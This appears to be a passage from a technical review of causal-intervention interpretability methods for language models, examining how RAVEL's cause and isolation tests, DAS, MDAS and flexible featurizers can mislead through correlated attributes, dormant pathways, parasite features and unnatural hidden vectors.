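RAVEL's results give some evidence against such an inference. Huang and colleagues report that when they swapped the MDAS country feature at layer 16 on new cities, the country usually transferred and other attributes rarely did. If Llama2-7B worked out the continent from the country after that layer, the continent should have changed about as often as the country. However, MDAS's training penalizes any change to the continent, so it may have found directions that affect the country answer while bypassing the inference.

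### Which label is right when attributes are logically tied

For their ripple-effects benchmark, Cohen and colleagues took 54 relations and listed by hand which other relations logically depend on each one. For example, changing a person's mother should also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. If RAVEL had such a list, "continent" would appear under "country", and many of its isolation pairs for the country would become cause pairs.

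The correct label for a swap depends on the layer where it is made as well as on the logical relation between the attributes. If the model has already looked up the continent by that layer, a clean country swap should leave the continent unchanged. If the model looks up the continent later, using the country, the swap should change the continent too.

Timezones are a special case because their names usually include the continent. If an intervention perfectly replaces Paris's continent with Tokyo's, the correct timezone in RAVEL is still "Europe/Paris". A model that began its answer with "Asia" would fail the isolation test, even if the feature encoded only the continent.

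A changed answer is also weak evidence of an inference. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after editing LLaMA with ROME, a method that rewrites weights in the model's MLP layers. The model kept its original answer in 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45% (for instance, by calling the fact unknown), and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. Isolation failures should be sorted the same way. Answers that match neither the source nor anything it implies suggest general damage, which supports neither joint storage nor a later inference.

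*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations among the model's internal representations. If so, many changes that look like logical consequences of an edit would instead come from the model storing facts together.

### Layers and tokens

For the MDAS country feature, isolation rises from about 0.5 at layer 8 to about 0.8 at layer 16. The cause score is already fairly high at layer 8. Features from earlier layers don't work on new cities.

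A likely reason is that the early vector mostly identifies the city, and later layers add facts about it. A swap at layer 8 would then replace Paris with Tokyo, and the later layers would retrieve Tokyo's language along with its country. Someone who tested only layer 8 might conclude that Llama2-7B stores the attributes together, when they are not separate yet at that layer.

Testing every layer reveals this, but the isolation score isn't enough on its own. Once the relevant information has moved from the city's name to later tokens, swapping the feature at that name does nothing, so isolation is nearly perfect. The rise in isolation up to layer 16 is more meaningful because swapping the feature at that layer still transfers the country about two-thirds of the time.

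The choice of token needs the same check. Huang and colleagues searched only the last token of each name and acknowledge that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers. Choosing the tokens with HyperDAS improved both the cause and isolation scores for cities, and swapping at four adjacent layers improved both for classes in MIOE. If a feature passes both tests only at another token, or only when the swap covers several tokens or layers, the original test failed because of where the swap was made.

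### Verbs, where each attribute identifies the word

The past tense of verbs is the most extreme case in RAVEL. These are the results for verbs that were not in the training data, in percent:

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 95.3 | 4.6 | 99.9 |
| DAS | 92.0 | 11.9 | 103.9 |
| DBM | 88.7 | 16.3 | 105.0 |
| RLAP | 87.3 | 15.8 | 103.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 87.3 | 15.4 | 102.7 |
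| Multi-task DBM | 70.5 | 32.8 | 103.3 |
| MDAS | 1.2 | 88.4 | 89.6 |

A clean feature's cause and isolation scores would sum to about 190, given the model's own errors. Six of the seven methods have sums close to 100, which is what we would expect if each swap either replaced the whole verb or left it alone. Adding isolation pairs to DAS training made the feature nearly inert rather than cleaner. The sums are similar on new templates with familiar verbs (102.0 for DAS and 91.5 for MDAS), so unfamiliar verbs don't explain the low sums.

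Verb attributes may be hard to separate because no two verbs in RAVEL share a past tense, definition, pronunciation or singular form. "Walked" therefore identifies the verb "walk", which is enough to produce "walks". Any feature that makes the later layers output "walked" also gives them the information they need for every other attribute. Knowing that a city is in Japan, however, isn't enough to identify it as Tokyo.

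A model can build most forms from the verb when a prompt requires them. It could still store the two forms in separate places and read each one only when needed, but it would gain little from doing so. If it builds the forms from the verb instead, a swap at the verb's token can only replace the verb, not one of its forms.

In Sun and colleagues' easier test on Llama3-8B, MDAS scored above 70% on both cause and isolation for verbs, which is evidence that uniqueness doesn't make separation impossible. The layer may also matter. Huang and colleagues report in their appendix that they swapped verbs at layer 7, about where the city attributes were still hard to separate. Testing later layers would be a sensible next step.

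Another test could use verbs that share one attribute but not the others. "Break" and "brake" sound the same, so swapping a feature that encodes only pronunciation from one to the other should change nothing. If the swap changes the past tense of "brake" to "broke", the feature also encodes which verb it is. RAVEL has no such pairs, because each of its verbs is pronounced differently.

### Sorting inputs by where the account holds

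A hypothesis can be right for some inputs and wrong for others, and an average score can hide this. To find the two groups, *Bucketing the Good Apples* swaps a feature between every pair of inputs in both directions, and links two inputs if both outputs match the causal model's predictions. It then looks for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

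This method works well on prompts that list ten people, each filling a different container, and end with a question about who filled one of them. The hypothesis is that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds the position of the right person in the list and then retrieves the name. According to the method, the hypothesis holds mainly for the first three positions and the last. Most pairs in that group involve different positions, so most swaps had to change the answer to pass.

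The paper reports that an MDAS feature for city language, trained at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 14.3% on held-out data, and about 10% of the pairs were linked. Sorting the cities produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of about 98%, but accuracy was very low for the remaining languages. A classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features reproduced the grouping with 90% accuracy. The paper concludes that MDAS isolated the language by "collapsing the target representation", leaving a feature that distinguishes a few large language groups.

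RAVEL reports a similar loss on Llama2-7B. On new templates, isolation training raised the language feature's isolation score from 27.7% to 90.3% but lowered its cause score from 54.0% to 20.0%.

But the 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because within a group of English-speaking cities, the correct output after every swap is still "English". A feature that does nothing would therefore also score close to 100%. It would link exactly those cities that share a language, so the largest groups would be those for the most common languages, which in RAVEL are English and Spanish. The classifier doesn't strengthen the evidence, since it may only be detecting which cities are English-speaking. Repeating the sorting without any swap would show whether the MDAS feature contributes anything to these groups.

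## What passing both tests does not establish

### Attributes and prompts outside the test

RAVEL tests a continent feature against five other attributes of a city. A language model may also encode the city's currency, its population and whether it lies on the coast, and the isolation score covers none of these.

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose a hidden vector has three coordinates whose signs encode a city's continent, its language and whether it is coastal. The base vector is $(1, 1, 1)$ and the source vector is $(-1, -1, -1)$. A researcher looking for a continent feature tests isolation only on language.

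| Direction swapped | Vector after the swap | Continent | Language | Coastal (untested) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(-1, 1, 1)$ | source's | base's | base's |
| $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(-1, 1, -1)$ | source's | base's | source's |

Both features pass both tests, and the two tested coordinates have identical values after the swap.

Every experiment tests a finite number of things, so the claim should name them. RAVEL can support the claim "separate from these five attributes" but not "holds only the continent." Subspace overlap is a reasonable way to choose which attributes to test next. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports that changing one behavior often disturbs another when their subspaces overlap, but that overlap alone doesn't reliably predict the size of the disturbance. Strong effects occur mainly when the disturbed subspace is also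 closely aligned with the one that drives the model's decision. Attributes chosen by overlap therefore still need testing.

A change can also go unnoticed if it appears only on untested prompts. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) build a small network whose output (A, B or C) depends on a hidden vector and a number supplied by the context. They alter the hidden vector to change the output from B to A. This works as intended until the context number exceeds 0.75, when the altered network outputs C. Without the alteration, the network outputs C only when the number is above 1.25. An experiment that used only numbers up to 0.75 would miss this error, and Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context.

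### Featurizers that supply the structure themselves

A rotation can only pick out directions that already exist in the hidden vector. More flexible featurizers can do much more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on the featurizer, any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task, so that every swap has the same effect on both. The proof makes five assumptions:

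1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables into its layers in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If a hidden state identifies its input, a complicated enough featurizer can compute any variable from it, whether or not the network does. If every output is reachable, the featurizer's inverse can always map the swapped coordinates to a hidden state that gives the predicted answer. The fifth assumption is needed because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so a network that gets the input wrong would fail on that pair.

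The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialized transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The hypothesized variable was the order of the names, either ABAB or ABBA. With an invertible neural network as the featurizer, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so the featurizer must have supplied the ability to do the task. The untrained models also violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

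A flexible featurizer can also erase differences between layers. In the small network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, linear featurizers find the intermediate variables in the early layers but do much worse in the third. A non-linear featurizer finds them almost perfectly in all three, so a claim about where the network stores the variables depends on the featurizer.

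Isolation pairs don't block the construction in general, because the theorem also applies to an algorithm that stores the country, continent and language as separate variables. It covers all of that algorithm's swaps, including those that should leave the output unchanged. The version of HyperDAS with weighted swaps scored about 94% on both tests together, so a flexible method can pass both in practice.

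But they may make it harder in one common case. The proof concerns whole layers, while RAVEL swaps the vector at a single token. In "Paris is in the continent of", the question comes after the name, so the vector at "Paris" can't encode which question will be asked. The same swapped vector has to produce "Asia" when the prompt goes on to ask for the continent, and the base's value when it asks for a different attribute. The third assumption doesn't guarantee that such a vector exists. Any added difficulty disappears if the question comes before the name, or if the swap is at the last token.

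Testing on new entities, as RAVEL's Entity setting does, is a better defense. The theorem shows that a suitable featurizer exists, but not that training on limited data will find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested the non-linear featurizer on names not used in training, its accuracy was low.

A second control is to train the same featurizer on a randomly initialized copy of the model. If it scores as well there, its score on the trained model is weak evidence of what the model learned. Linear featurizers do better on this control than non-linear ones. On the largest Pythia model, which began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, the accuracy of linear featurizers roughly followed the model's own, while an eight-layer non-linear featurizer was nearly perfect throughout training. But linear featurizers sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also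 have learned part of it.

The simplest control is to allow only linear featurizers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that there is no principled way to choose which featurizers to allow, and that linear ones will miss any variable that a model stores non-linearly. It is an open question how much this matters. Small recurrent networks have non-linear "onion" representations, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. On that evidence, a linear limit misses little in these models. It would also be hard to show convincingly that a model has such a variable, because a featurizer that could detect it could also create one that the model doesn't have.

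### Swaps that use a pathway the model doesn't

Linear features have a problem of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap along a single direction can change the output as predicted through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x) \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

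The information reaches the output through $h_3$. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ *disconnected* because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The output does depend on $h_2$, which is *dormant* because it is zero on every input.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and the correct output, 5. Swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve $h_3$, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This swap takes the difference between the inputs in $h_1$ and adds half of it to $h_2$, whose weight of 2 restores the full difference in the output.

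The misleading direction can also pass an isolation test. If we put two copies of this network side by side, one for $x$ and one for a second number $z$, patching the misleading direction for $x$ changes the first output to the source's value and leaves the second unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to look for the position of the subject's name in the hidden neurons of one MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to indirect object identification. This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on anything later. For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the two names, and how often it changed the answer:

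| What the swap copies | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

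In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three important attention heads don't read, which made little difference. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it.

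In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They mainly argue that the check also rejects good directions. They split the $h_3$ direction of the copying network into a part that the output weights ignore, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part that the weights use, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would count the obviously correct direction as an illusion.

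That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. A swap normally uses a direction of length one, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. The reply incorrectly says in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the objection still holds in another form, because the check also gives 5 for the misleading direction once it is rescaled. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the correct direction's result. Either way, the check doesn't identify the misleading direction in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

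Wu and colleagues also question the experiments, regarding 4.2% as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. A large reduction in logit difference may not change any answers. For example, if the model gives the correct name a probability of 50.5% and the swap lowers it to 50.25%, the reduction is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that a direction can pass such a test by producing the one answer it was trained on.

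The two groups agree on the measurements (Wu and colleagues got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream) but disagree about what a direction like the one in the MLP is. It could be a real part of the mechanism whose effect another direction normally cancels, and Wu and colleagues say a well-supported case of this would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that cancellation is possible, and that in the copying network a change of coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the natural one. But they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This seems to be the best evidence in the dispute, because training can't have put a mechanism into random weights.

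RAVEL and most of MIB use the residual stream, where this problem should be rarer. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that it can still occur there if the featurizer is slightly more flexible than a rotation. When a rotation is used to swap one direction, the swap reads the difference between the inputs and writes the change along that same direction. A general invertible linear map can read along $a$ and write along $b$:

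$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + b\,a^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}), \qquad a^\top b = 1$$

Suppose the first coordinate is the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and the second is the number of the verb (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). The base is $(-1, -1)$ and the source is $(1, -1)$. With $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, the swap gives $(-1, 1)$. This makes the verb plural without changing the gender, so there appears to be a clean feature through which a female subject causes a plural verb. A rotation that swaps one direction can move the second coordinate only as far as 0.

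In pythia-1b, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained features of this kind that made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences, although no competent model of English works that way. Rotations had a weaker effect. The same method found a "carry" feature in Llama-3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. But deleting the feature's two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and the method could also use the carry direction to change sums by amounts other than 10. The small drop isn't conclusive, since models sometimes compensate for deleted parts, but together the two results suggest that the featurizer made the connection between the carry and the answer. *Parasite Features* also proves that, under stricter conditions, rotations can produce such features.

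### Hidden vectors the model never produces

In the copying network, natural hidden vectors have the form $(x, 0, x)$. The misleading swap produced $(3, 2, 1)$ and swapping the correct coordinate produced $(1, 0, 5)$, neither of which has this form. Grant and colleagues show that unnatural vectors are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc. Taking the first coordinate from its rightmost point and the second from its topmost point gives a vector whose distance from the center is $\sqrt{2}$ times the disc's radius. If we try enough pairs, some swap will produce a vector outside the natural set for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

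RAVEL's labels require unnatural combinations of attributes. For example, perfectly swapping Tokyo's continent into Paris should give the vector of a French city in Asia, which the model has never needed to produce.

An unnatural vector is harmless for most claims if what is unusual about it doesn't affect later layers, for example because they use only the sign of a coordinate and the swap changes only its size. It can mislead if it triggers a computation that natural inputs never trigger. Grant and colleagues construct a network where adding the average difference between two classes changes the decision as intended, but on some inputs only through a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. When they move the altered vector back among the natural ones, the unit turns off and the decision no longer changes.

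They also tested three common methods, including a version of DAS, and found that all three produce swapped vectors that depart from natural ones. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods' results. To reduce the departure, they add a term to the training loss that pulls each swapped vector toward the average of natural vectors with the same variable values. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term made the swapped vectors more natural without lowering accuracy. On synthetic data, features with more natural swaps also transferred better to new classes. But this term requires natural examples of the intended combination, and there are none for a French city in Asia.

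Another option is to flag unnatural vectors. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far a swapped vector is from the average natural one, scaled by how much natural vectors vary in each direction. By default it flags distances above 2. That threshold is far too low for vectors with many coordinates. If natural vectors followed a normal distribution, a typical one with 4,096 coordinates would be at a distance of about 64. Setting the threshold from held-out natural vectors would be better. The library also labels a flagged swap "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. A successful swap has to have a large effect, so this label can't distinguish a good feature from a misleading one.

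Natural-looking vectors don't prove that a feature is good either. In the gender example, the swap produced the vector of a male subject with a plural verb, which the model may well produce for "The men". *Parasite Features* points out that such a swap can result in a vector that the model often computes, but from other inputs.

### What better pairs can and can't fix

Testing more attributes and more varied prompts reduces the risk of an untested side effect but can't remove it. Sorting the inputs by where the causal model's predictions hold, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* does, also helps. Test pairs with new entities expose featurizers that have memorized their training data. The comparison with a random network is more useful for featurizers that supply structure in a more general way.

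Choosing pairs carefully helps less with unnatural vectors, because avoiding them conflicts with testing isolation. If the base and source have the same language, swapping the continent is more likely to give a natural combination, but researchers can't use the pair to test whether the language leaked. When attributes are strongly correlated, the pairs that test isolation best often produce the strangest vectors. Researchers therefore also have to compare the swapped vectors with natural ones.

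No choice of base and source pairs can rule out an unused pathway. In the copying network, for example, the correct and misleading directions give the same output for every possible pair. Ruling one out requires evidence of how the model uses the direction without intervention. For their residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues checked that the attention heads known to send the position signal write to it. They also compared it with the direction that most affects where the later heads attend. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, versus about 0.03 for random directions.

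For cause pairs, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a comparison with a full-vector swap at the same place. That comparison would have raised suspicion about the MLP direction, because copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the original answer. Deleting the subspace on ordinary inputs, as in the carry experiment, tests whether the model depends on that subspace at all.
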